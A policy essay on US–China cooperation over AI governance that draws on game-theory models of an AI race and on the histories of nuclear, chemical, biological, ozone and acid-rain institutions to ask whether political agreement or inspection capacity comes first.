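| Question | Most likely problem | Main reason | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Quarrel over whose standard wins | Shared methods save work, but switching is costly | Some tests reveal secrets |
| Testing before release | Prisoner's dilemma | A developer that waits may lose customers | Customers may come to demand tests |
| Incident warnings | Stag hunt | Warnings are most useful if both sides send them | A warning can expose a weakness |
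| Loss of control | Stag hunt, if leaders accept the danger | Even the winner of a race could suffer | Some leaders think the danger is small |
| Access to chips | Deadlock | The US withholds what China wants | The two may only be bargaining hard |
| Pace of development | Disputed | Each side fears falling behind | Some governments want speed anyway |

Most governments would gain from test methods that let them trust one another's results. But a test of what an AI model knows about biological weapons may contain sensitive information, so an institute might share its general methods and withhold the dangerous questions.

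Whether testing before release is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether a developer would still gain by skipping tests if it knew that its rivals were doing them. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from game-theory scenarios, treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt and a race for more capable systems as a prisoner's dilemma. The evidence on companies suggests that testing, like the race, is a prisoner's dilemma. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that leading developers rushed releases and fell short of promises to invest in safety. If large customers refused to buy untested models, developers would gain less by skipping tests, and the problem would look more like a stag hunt.

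Warnings about incidents are easy to send and can be valuable to receive, which may be why the US and Chinese governments were able to announce an incident channel in 2026. But a company that reports how an attacker got into its systems also tells its competitors where it is weak, and a government that expects to receive warnings whether or not it sends any may decide to send none.

Loss of control means that a developer can no longer direct or stop its own system. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a stag hunt because loss of control also threatens the winner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by ranking the outcomes for each side. From best to worst, they are nobody racing, racing alone, both racing, and holding back alone. A leader who thinks disaster unlikely might rank racing alone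 first, which would turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) illustrates how much depends on that estimate of the danger. In each round, two players who choose unsafe development earn 2 each, while two who choose safety earn 1 each. Each round alone is a deadlock, but unsafe choices also add to a player's risk of losing everything. Over the whole game, two players who always choose safety can expect 59 each, while two who never do can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better if the chance of disaster is above about 13%. Two governments that want the same things but disagree about this probability could see the same negotiation as different games.

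Access to chips looks like a deadlock because the United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips and China objects. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could check how buyers use exported chips, American companies could sell more of them while the government still met its security aims. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that only countries under international oversight should be allowed to import such chips. If the United States and China would both accept an arrangement of this kind, their dispute is about terms and is not a true deadlock, but neither proposal shows that they would.

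There is even less agreement about the pace of development. Baker and colleagues observe that lawmakers in both countries seemed to retreat from strict proposals because they feared falling behind. This is a prisoner's dilemma if each government would accept a slower pace as long as the other did too. If either wants rapid development regardless, it is a deadlock, and better monitoring would not slow either government down.

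### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competition affects safety. Several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

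A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, it does not care who wins. Each team's capability varies randomly between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability decides the race, but when μ is small, a team can get ahead by cutting precautions.

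Suppose n teams are competing and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds danger. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if μ/(en) is more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore both reduce safety.

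When μ is 1, dropping all precautions gives a team as much advantage as the largest possible difference in skill. The model's equations then give the following risks of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
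| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The teams in the model are safest when they know least about their own and each other's capability. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that sees a close rival. This is a reason for an international AI body not to publish how close each country is to a given goal. It doesn't count against inspecting whether countries keep their safety commitments, because the information in the model is only about capability.

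The percentages follow entirely from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model assumes that there is one race with one winner, that all teams are equally hostile to each other, and that none can make an agreement or punish a breach. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that capabilities may be uncertain, hostility may vary, and a race may develop over time. The model also gives enormous weight to coming first. If several developers reach similar capabilities within months of each other, as they often have so far, each has less reason to take risks. The model is most useful for showing which changes make the race safer. Having fewer teams usually does, and reducing hostility always does.

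### How quickly a breach could come to light

The delay before a violation is discovered, L, differs greatly between rules. If developers must publish a test report before they release a model, anyone can see on the day of release whether the report exists. It takes longer to find out whether the tests were honest. A secret training run may never be discovered, although the largest ones leave more evidence. Baker and colleagues concentrate on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, long enough to give inspectors some time to notice them.

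They divide the inspectors' task in two: confirming that declared uses of chips follow the rules, and making sure that nobody is running undeclared projects in known or hidden data centres. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals, checks on chip activity could catch forbidden work as it happens, whereas audits of declared training runs find false declarations only afterwards. A system that relied on audits would therefore have a longer L in the formula.

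| What inspectors check | Usable now or soon | Still needs research | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Counting chips on site | Security features that record what a chip does | Suppliers may be untrustworthy; old chips may need replacing |
| Data centres | Visits and remote video | Continuous monitoring that resists deception | Intrusive; visits take many staff |
| Training runs | Declarations and basic audits | Network recorders, power sensors, partial re-running | A cheat may disguise the work |
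| Staff | Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Better protection from state pressure | Accomplices may stay loyal or lie |

Visits to data centres are the most familiar method, with precedents in nuclear and chemical inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as ready to use but notes that they need many staff and cannot monitor continuously. Seven of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include on-site inspectors, while four include monitoring built into chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers remote video fairly well established too, and suggests using export controls to try out methods for wider agreements. These methods would detect violations, but governments would still have to decide how to respond.

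Staff may be the quickest source of information about a hidden project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that whistleblower programmes and interviews would take less than a year to set up. It proposes asylum for whistleblowers and interviews in neutral places, where staff would be safer. Both methods work best when many people know about a breach and some object to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) expects whistleblowers to come forward, because states would sign such an agreement only if concern about AI were widespread. This expectation seems optimistic for a small military project whose staff the government has chosen for their loyalty.

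The technical checks are less mature. Belfield describes sending a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the delay doesn't show the auditor what the chip is doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips without requiring both sides to trust the same processor. Someone would still have to work out from the record what the chips had been doing. Baker and colleagues think cheats could evade most checks on chips and their connections until researchers have made considerable progress. Their report is a working paper that had not gone through formal peer review.

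Inspectors would need much more access to enforce a limit on research than to enforce a limit on large training runs, because an important idea may need only a few people and a modest number of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers monitoring software on researchers' work devices that inspectors would supervise. Many companies already use similar software, but they do not let foreign officials oversee it.

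Secrecy is the most serious political objection. An inspector who can confirm what a model learned may also learn how to copy it. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory in the 1950s for a similar reason. According to Fearon, when an American envoy promised that inspectors would not spy, Nikita Khrushchev replied that a mouse in a room with cheese would go for the cheese. The two governments made progress where they could check compliance from outside. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each side could detect for itself, and satellites later let each side count the other's missiles. Satellite images can show where a large data centre is, but not what its chips are computing.

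Researchers hope to reduce the problem with tools that examine secret data and report only whether the developer followed the rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that AI systems could be ready to do this in one to four years. But each side would have to trust the tool. Baker and colleagues also warn that monitoring could still hinder innovation or give too much power to whoever controls it. Governments might also have to pay for secure sensors, separate computers for analysis and replacements for chips with weak security.

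The approach is more promising if frontier AI continues to depend on large concentrations of chips. Belfield notes that many stages of chip production involve only one to three companies, and that the largest data centres are expensive and hard to hide. If developers can train strong models on far fewer chips, or spread the work over many small sites, L could become much longer. A limit on computing could also miss a dangerous model that needed little computing. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors can confirm compliance with a technical rule that fails to reduce the risk governments care about.

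### Signs of a wrong diagnosis

A government that says it fears cheating should welcome better monitoring. In 1955 the Eisenhower administration proposed Open Skies, a plan for mutual aerial inspection. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supported it mainly because it would relieve public pressure for arms control while the United States continued an arms race in which it was doing well. If a government asks for verification but loses interest once it becomes feasible, fear of cheating was probably not its main objection.

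The opposite mistake is to see deadlock where a government is bargaining hard. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials in the 1950s preferred an unrestricted arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with the Soviet Union. Fearon reads the evidence differently. Dulles wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet economy could not keep up forever and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. He seems to have wanted an agreement later, on better terms. Someone studying the dispute over chips should therefore check whether offers change when costs rise, a deadline approaches or another benefit becomes available. A government in deadlock would not change its offers in response to these developments unless they altered what it wanted.

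A stag hunt is the wrong description if a government has good evidence that its rival is holding back and still races ahead. That government wanted to race even if its rival held back, so an institution that only provides reassurance will not be enough. Similarly, if institutes adopt a common test method but secretly weaken it for their own country's models, they have more than a coordination problem.

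A lack of argument about cheating can also mislead, because governments have little reason to negotiate seriously over a strict rule they consider unenforceable. Fearon expects them to sign vague agreements instead or not to negotiate at all. The four AI summit declarations set up no inspections, but they also contained few commitments worth inspecting.

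## Checking whether agreement or capacity came first

Governments may have to want the same thing before they will pay for inspectors, or they may need inspectors before they take a strict rule seriously. The AI bodies are too new to show which comes first, but several weapons and pollution institutions have decades of records that show what the leading governments wanted before each body existed and whether they later changed their minds.

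### Two views of what institutions do

After the Cold War, Western leaders promised to keep Europe peaceful by extending organisations such as NATO to the east. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, replied that institutions have "minimal influence on state behavior". Realists like Mearsheimer think that states compete for power because they have no higher authority to call on for help and can never be sure of each other's intentions. A government considering a deal will therefore worry both that its rival may cheat and that its rival may gain more. Rivals can still cooperate when a deal roughly reflects their relative power, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in arms control. But the strongest states write the rules to suit themselves. In this view, NATO was an American tool for managing the Soviet threat, and the balance of power kept the peace.

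In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) also assumed that states are self-interested and that power shapes institutions, and they expected no cooperation where governments see no benefit in it. But they argued that governments with something to gain together can still fail to get it, because they lack information about each other or cannot settle on one of several possible deals. An institution can supply the information and make one deal the obvious choice. They also asked why governments would put so much money and reputation into institutions that make no difference.

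So neither side expected an institution to produce agreement between states with completely opposed aims. The claim that an institution can do so is much stronger, and it needs evidence that contact with an institution changed what a government wanted.

Mearsheimer said that the evidence against his view would be cooperation that fear of cheating would have prevented without an institution. He found very little. The International Energy Agency, which Western oil importers had founded to coordinate their response to shortages, failed in the 1979 crisis. The European Community helped Britain keep its partners' sanctions on Argentina in place during the 1982 Falklands War, but Mearsheimer thought this deal was easy to make and did not require the Community. Keohane and Martin disagreed, arguing that Britain had won over the other members partly through concessions on the Community's budget,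 and that without the Community the budget and the sanctions would not have been linked. They also pointed out that the United States, which was not a member, gave its support later than the members did.

Evidence that institutions make no difference once power and interests are taken into account would damage Keohane and Martin's own theory. They suggested looking for times when power or interests changed quickly and the institution stayed the same, as happened with NATO at the end of the Cold War. Mearsheimer had predicted in 1990 that the United States would probably leave Europe once the Soviet threat was gone and that the alliance might then fall apart. Five years later, NATO was preparing to take in new members. Realists can answer that Washington kept NATO because it still served American power, but their theory is hard to test if it fits both NATO's collapse and its survival.

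Keohane and Martin cite a cleaner test by the political scientist Ronald Mitchell. He studied rules against oil pollution at sea and found that compliance depended on the type of rule. Rules requiring ships to have particular kinds of tanks greatly reduced deliberate discharges. Mitchell had allowed for other plausible causes, so the design of the rules seems to have caused the reduction.

The order of events is a first indication of which view fits a case. If the leading powers changed their minds for reasons unrelated to an institution, and the institution then grew, political agreement came first. If the institution's staff, data or meetings already existed and helped change their minds, capacity came first. But something else may have caused both the agreement and the capacity, so each case also has to be checked for other explanations.

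### The plan to internationalise the atom

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A group of American consultants, with Robert Oppenheimer as their physicist, proposed an international authority that would own the materials and plants needed to make them. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants relied less on inspection than on the authority's own scientists, who would do the dangerous work themselves. They deliberately left enforcement out of their report to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator at the UN, added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

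Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted a ban on the bomb first and controls afterwards, and he refused to give up the veto. The Americans were rapidly demobilising in Europe and would not surrender their bombs until controls were in place. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The majority could not put the proposals into effect because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

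Soviet documents published in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* suggest a deadlock, although the dispute over who should move first looks like a problem of trust between two governments that both wanted control. In November 1946, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov got Stalin's approval to call for permanent international inspection, but he suggested it because the Americans were attacking Soviet proposals for leaving it out. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up American weapons either.

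A milder proposal might have kept the talks going longer, but it would hardly have stopped Stalin's programme. The Baruch Plan is therefore good evidence that designing a powerful body does not create agreement. It is much weaker evidence of what a working body can do, because the body it proposed was never set up.

### Nuclear inspections from 1957 to 1997

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began in 1957 with a smaller task. The United States wanted to export civilian nuclear technology without spreading nuclear weapons, and by the end of 1959 it had cooperation agreements with 42 countries. These agreements required safeguards, which are inspections and records used to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA was to take over much of this work.

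David Fischer, a South African diplomat who helped draft the IAEA's statute and then worked at the agency for 25 years, was well informed but not neutral. Fischer (2007) recalls that the Soviet Union compared safeguards to a spider's web for trapping developing countries, while several West European governments saw them as a threat to Euratom, their own nuclear body. The first general safeguards system, in 1961, covered only research reactors of up to 100 megawatts. Inspectors had to give at least a week's notice, and the host government chose their route and could send an official with them.

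In 1963 the Soviet Union unexpectedly began to support safeguards. Fischer attributes this to better relations with Washington after the Cuban missile crisis, a quarrel with China, and above all Soviet worry about West Germany's nuclear programme. None of these resulted from the IAEA's work. The agency's board was soon able to approve safeguards rules for nearly all types of nuclear plant. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material.

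The political change came first, but the IAEA's earlier work influenced what governments did with it. Negotiators of the NPT could build on an inspection system that already worked on a small scale. They also benefited from a clause that let a state invite inspectors to its own plants. In a 1997 article published by the IAEA, Fischer wrote that the United States had persuaded Thailand to propose this clause in 1956. Most delegates thought it was naive. "What nation in its right mind would inflict safeguards upon itself?" Fischer asked. The IAEA later used the clause to inspect the many states that joined the NPT.

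West Germany and Japan worried about industrial espionage and resented that the NPT left plants in the nuclear-armed states uninspected. Since the treaty would have been of little value without them, they obtained concessions. The 1971 safeguards system limited routine inspections to agreed points in plants that the government had declared. The United States had strong leverage too, because once the NPT was in force, it could not legally supply fuel to West German, Belgian or Italian reactors until those countries ratified the treaty and accepted full IAEA safeguards. They ratified in 1975, after the IAEA had agreed to share inspections with Euratom.

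Because inspections were limited to declared plants, they missed a large secret weapons programme in Iraq, a party to the NPT since 1969. Inspectors discovered it only in 1991. IAEA staff had speculated about hidden plants as early as the 1960s but had expected intelligence agencies to find them.

The IAEA's secretariat responded by presenting two sets of measures to the board in 1995. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* explains that the first set relied on existing powers. For example, inspectors would assess a country's nuclear programme as a whole instead of plant by plant. The second set needed new legal authority and became the Model Additional Protocol, which the board approved in 1997. The protocol gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it. Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating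 History* (2014) recounts that the secretariat and the member states were both willing to proceed as if new authority was needed. This spared them a long argument about how much the old agreements already allowed.

This is the best nuclear evidence that capacity matters. A war exposed the failure in Iraq, and the end of the Cold War made governments more willing to correct it, but the proposals came from staff who knew where the old system was weak. A realist would point out that the IAEA still depended on the major powers. Fischer thought its effectiveness rested largely on American support. It also relied on other countries' intelligence. American satellites revealed two undeclared facilities in North Korea, and in 1977 a Soviet satellite had spotted South Africa preparing for a nuclear test.

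### Two weapons bans with different inspection rules

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, which offered little to a country that already had nuclear ones. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. It banned the weapons completely but provided no inspectors. A state that suspected another of violating the ban could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

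The two powers agreed to the same ban but did not put it into practice in the same way. The Soviet government signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and it was 1992 before President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility.

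In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol that would require declarations and allow visits to laboratories and factories. The United States rejected the chairman's draft in July 2001. The Bush administration argued that visits would not catch violators, because the same equipment can produce vaccines and weapons, and that they could expose American biodefence work and companies' secrets. In December it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the negotiations collapsed. China and Iran had also objected to parts of the draft, so American support might not have been enough to save it. Nearly 25 years later, President Trump offered to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

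The chemical weapons talks went differently. In 1984 the United States proposed inspecting any suspected site at short notice. The Soviet Union refused, but Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted the principle in 1987. The two governments agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons, and the next year the first President Bush dropped the US demand to keep a small reserve. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993. When it took effect in 1997, its members set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) with its own inspectors.

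Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, more than 70,000 tonnes, and the United States finished last in 2023. The convention deserves only part of the credit, since Congress had ordered the destruction of most American stocks in 1985. The superpowers also changed their positions before the OPCW existed. But some practical capacity came before the agreement. During the talks, governments carried out trial inspections at chemical plants, which gave negotiators evidence that a strict inspection system could work. The chemical industry also helped work out rules that would protect its secrets.

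Syria joined the OPCW under Russian and American pressure after a sarin attack near Damascus in 2013. Inspectors oversaw the destruction of the weapons it declared, but chemical attacks continued. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN inquiry into who was responsible. The OPCW's members then voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify the attackers. A majority could use the existing organisation to go further than one of its most powerful members wanted, though this did not undo the harm or force Syria to comply.

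The two bans suggest that technical feasibility can affect political agreement. A militarily useful chemical arsenal requires tonnes of material and usually large plants, whereas a small laboratory can grow a dangerous pathogen, so governments could expect more from chemical inspectors. The comparison is imperfect because the Cold War was ending when governments concluded the chemical talks, and a different American administration rejected the biological protocol.

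### Ozone and the American calculation

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators and spray cans when scientists warned in 1974 that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. By the time the Montreal Protocol set international limits in 1987, the US government had already done much of its persuading at home. It had banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

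In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency put figures on the American interest in the protocol. It estimated the effects through 2165, in 1985 dollars:

| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries follow the protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | $3,554 billion |
| The US acts alone | $1,363 billion | $21 billion | $1,342 billion |

Most of the benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer. The totals are imprecise because they depend on the value given to a life and on guesses about the distant future. But even if the cost had been fifty times higher, the United States would have gained by acting alone. By the agency's estimates, then, the country had no reason to cheat, which is a much easier starting point than a prisoner's dilemma.

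Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, explains by American calculations of cost and benefit why the United States readily accepted limits on CFCs but rejected the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Britain was slower to accept limits on CFCs and keener to limit greenhouse gases. Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, summarise his explanation as a difference in how the two countries saw their own costs and benefits. The same two governments negotiated both agreements and took nearly opposite positions, so familiarity with environmental diplomacy cannot explain their positions. Sunstein also notes that the present generation bears the costs of climate policy first, while later generations gain most.

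The ozone institutions influenced countries' decisions as well as reflecting what Washington wanted. Their rules restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and in 1990 members created a fund to pay developing countries' costs. The fund and the trade rules made joining more attractive to China, which joined the protocol in 1991, and India, which joined in 1992, without either needing to change its view of the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, also helped by announcing in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and substitutes made later cuts cheaper. Scientific panels gave members a common account of the damage.

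### Acid rain and the German forests

The European agreement on air pollution is the most promising case for capacity coming first. In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén warned in a newspaper that sulphur from abroad was making rain acidic. *Combatting “Acid Rain”* recounts that most people then saw air pollution as a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. The main polluting countries did not want to spend money protecting lakes in other countries.

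Research came before negotiation. From 1972 to 1975, the OECD investigated how pollution moved across borders, according to IVL, the Swedish environmental research institute. In 1977 European countries, including some from the Soviet bloc, started a shared monitoring programme called EMEP, which collected measurements and emissions data from each country and used models to estimate whose sulphur fell where. Governments signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution in 1979, after a Soviet initiative and with strong support from Norway. The polluters had insisted on a text without targets or timetables.

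Six years later, 21 states agreed to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount that crossed their borders, by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. They already had an established way to estimate emissions and track where the pollution went. A polluting country could still refuse to pay for cuts, but it could less easily deny that its pollution reached Scandinavia. In 1994 negotiators used similar models to set different targets for different countries, based partly on how much acid the soil and water could absorb. Such a bargain seems very unlikely without years of shared data.

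The rival explanation is that West Germany changed its mind. It had resisted controls until about 1982, when reports of dying forests caused alarm at home. German soil scientists had their own evidence, and the Green Party was gaining votes. The government ordered power stations to install cleaning equipment and began pressing the rest of the European Community to act. This gave supporters of binding cuts a large industrial ally.

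Britain is a useful comparison because it took part in the same monitoring programme and meetings. *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe* (1983) noted that Britain and West Germany, Western Europe's main sulphur polluters, were taking dramatically different approaches. Britain did not sign the 1985 agreement, so shared data was not enough to change a government's mind, at least within those few years. Britain accepted the 1994 targets, but by then its electricity companies were switching from coal to gas for commercial reasons.

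Countries that were already cutting emissions were also more likely to join the 1985 agreement. Sweden, for example, had cut its sulphur dioxide emissions by more than 40% in about a decade before it. In a 2005 article, the political scientists Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova compared countries that ratified the agreement with those that did not and found no clear effect of the agreement itself on emissions. Their result does not rule out an effect of the monitoring, which covered both groups and began years earlier. Monitoring probably helped Germans see their forests as part of an international problem and helped diplomats express that concern in numbers, though nobody can say how long this would have taken without it.

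### Chinese diplomats in arms control

An international institution could also change a government's aims through the people who attend its meetings. Alastair Iain Johnston examined this in *Social States*, his 2008 book on China in international institutions from 1980 to 2000. China entered the Conference on Disarmament, the main forum for arms control talks, in 1980 with few specialists. Its delegates at first copied other delegations' procedures and vocabulary. As the work grew, the government needed more people who understood it, and these experts gained a place in policymaking.

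Johnston distinguished this copying from social influence, in which governments follow a rule to gain approval or avoid criticism without believing in it, and from persuasion, in which officials come to think the rule is right. His main example of social influence is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which China signed in 1996. China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a ban would make it harder for China to catch up. Johnston found no threat or reward large enough to explain the signature. He thought Chinese leaders did not want to be seen blocking a treaty that most of the world supported.

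He found signs of persuasion in the ASEAN Regional Forum, an Asia-Pacific security dialogue that cannot punish anyone. Chinese officials were suspicious of the forum when it began in 1994. By 1997 China was co-hosting a meeting on measures to build confidence between armed forces, and officials who dealt with the forum had begun to defend such cooperation both internally and in public.

Other explanations remain possible. China completed a last series of nuclear tests before signing the ban, which it has never ratified. The forum demanded little and gave Beijing a way to argue against American alliances. Diplomats may have used cooperative language because it helped their careers, and the leaders who could overrule them did not attend the meetings. Johnston's study is good evidence that an institution can change how a rival's specialists think and what its government considers embarrassing,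 but weaker evidence that these changes will survive a serious conflict of interest.

### What the order of events suggests

| Case | Earlier position | What governments created | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 1945: Stalin orders a bomb | Only a forum for talks | Plan effectively dead by early 1947 |
| Nuclear safeguards | 1950s: US wants controlled exports; many others distrust inspection | IAEA, 1957 | Soviet support, 1963; NPT in force, 1970; wider powers, 1997 |
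| Biological weapons | 1969: US renounces them | Ban without inspectors, 1972 | Secret Soviet programme; protocol collapses, 2001 |
| Chemical weapons | 1987–91: superpowers accept inspection and destruction | Treaty, 1993; OPCW, 1997 | Declared stocks destroyed by 2023; power to name attackers, 2018 |
| Ozone | 1978: US bans most CFC sprays | Convention, 1985; limits, 1987 | Phase-out and fund, 1990; China and India join |
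| Air pollution | 1970s: main polluters oppose cuts | Monitoring, 1977; convention, 1979 | West Germany changes course, 1982; binding cuts, 1985 |
| China and arms control | Few specialists; suspicion of multilateral talks | China joins an existing forum, 1980 | Signs test ban, 1996 |

Political agreement usually came first when a rule required a powerful state to give something up. The Soviet Union refused in 1946 and the United States refused in 2001, and none of the inspection systems on offer could change that. Mearsheimer's account fits these refusals well and also explains why Soviet policy on safeguards changed when Moscow became worried about West Germany.

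His account explains less well what happened after governments had agreed on something small. The United States and its customers agreed on limited inspections, so the IAEA had a tested system when the Soviet Union changed its position. European governments agreed to measure pollution while they still disagreed about reducing it. The ozone negotiators began with a convention that set no limits and later won over China and India with money and trade rules. In each case governments founded a body through a limited agreement, and that body made a wider agreement easier. This is close to what Keohane and Martin would expect, and it fits the record better than the claim that either agreement or capacity simply came first.

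The early agreement has to include the states whose conduct matters, or at least give them a reason to join. The body needs a procedure for revising its rules and something useful to offer when politics changes, such as tested inspections, trusted data or money. It also needs luck, because it may not control when that happens. The IAEA did not cause the events that led Moscow to support safeguards, and EMEP did not cause German voters' concern about forests. Some bodies never get such an opportunity. Members of the biological weapons convention met regularly for decades but could not agree on inspections.

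These are famous cases, and scholars have studied successful institutions more than obscure ones that achieved nothing. A complete list would probably contain many bodies that began with a limited agreement and never went beyond it.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

OpenAI's founders proposed a body like the IAEA for superintelligence in 2023, and Guterres supported the idea. Less than a year later, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observed that the search for a single institution had faded. It predicted several overlapping bodies and warned that dissatisfied governments could play them off against one another.

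The nuclear comparison is strongest on supplies. Frontier developers need specialised chips, just as reactor operators needed American fuel. Governments coordinate nuclear export controls through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods it covers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, more than many steps in the AI supply chain. His proposed condition on chip imports would work much like the American condition on fuel.

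The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the leading powers keep their weapons and mainly restrained everyone else. Frontier AI safety rules would have to restrain companies in the United States and China, the two countries with the most to lose from such rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent in this respect, because the countries with the largest arsenals destroyed their own. But those countries had already decided that chemical weapons were of limited use, and neither the US nor the Chinese government thinks that about AI.

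Checking how people use a trained model is more like checking for biological weapons. The same model can help a vaccine researcher or a weapon maker, and a copy takes up little space. In 2001 the United States objected that visits to biological sites would miss cheats and reveal secrets, and governments could raise almost the same objections in talks on inspecting AI laboratories.

AI also lacks anything like the American ozone estimate, which showed a large benefit to the United States from limiting CFCs even if it acted alone. Substitutes for CFCs also soon appeared. Governments disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, so no such estimate would convince them all. Measurement is harder too. Norway could collect acid rain on its own territory without Britain's permission, but a government cannot examine an unreleased foreign model unless the developer or its government allows it.

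*International AI Institutions* warns that proposals modelled on decades-old institutions may underestimate how much diplomacy has changed. States now often prefer to extend existing rules or organisations, and the United States has moved away from treaties towards non-binding agreements. These changes may make it easier to start small but harder to secure a legal commitment later.

Belfield's plan for an international AI agency follows the gradual path of the older institutions. National institutes would first test frontier models and develop the Network. Governments would then agree on safeguards through the AI summits, monitor compliance and try out data-centre inspections. He acknowledges that the nuclear system took decades to build. Eighteen years passed between Odén's article and the first binding sulphur cuts, and forty between the IAEA's founding and the Additional Protocol. Acid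 rain's chemistry stayed the same while governments argued, but an AI body would have to keep changing its tests as developers released new models.

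## Choosing subjects on which rivals can agree

The nuclear inspectors and the European air pollution monitors started with tasks that rival governments could accept, and stricter rules came years later. An AI body that hopes to grow in the same way needs a first subject on which competitors will work together. In the early 1960s, the United States found one with its main enemy, the Soviet Union. It shared the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, locks that American engineers had developed to stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

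### What rivals can share

Sharing the locks made sense because an unauthorised nuclear explosion could have started a war that destroyed both countries. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. A Soviet bomb with a lock was no more powerful than one without, so the United States gave up no military advantage. For the same reasons, an AI subject is a good candidate for agreement when the harm would hurt both sides, the exchange would reveal little of value, and neither side would give up a lead.

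| Subject | Do both lose from the harm? | What might the exchange reveal? | Does either give up a lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Yes | Almost nothing | No |
| Keeping powerful models from terrorists | Yes | Little, if the talks stay general | No |
| Incident warnings | Yes, if the harm can spread | A company's weak points | No |
| Tests for knowledge of weapons | Yes | How to build a weapon or a better model | Possibly |
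| Slower AI development | Disputed | A great deal, if inspectors check it | Yes, the leader does |

The drawback of these conditions is that an agreement in which nobody gives up anything is likely to be shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. A better subject is therefore one that requires little of governments now but produces something they can use later, as the European pollution measurements did. For example, two governments that agree on what counts as an AI incident will have a definition ready if they later decide to make reporting compulsory.

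### A ranking of technical topics

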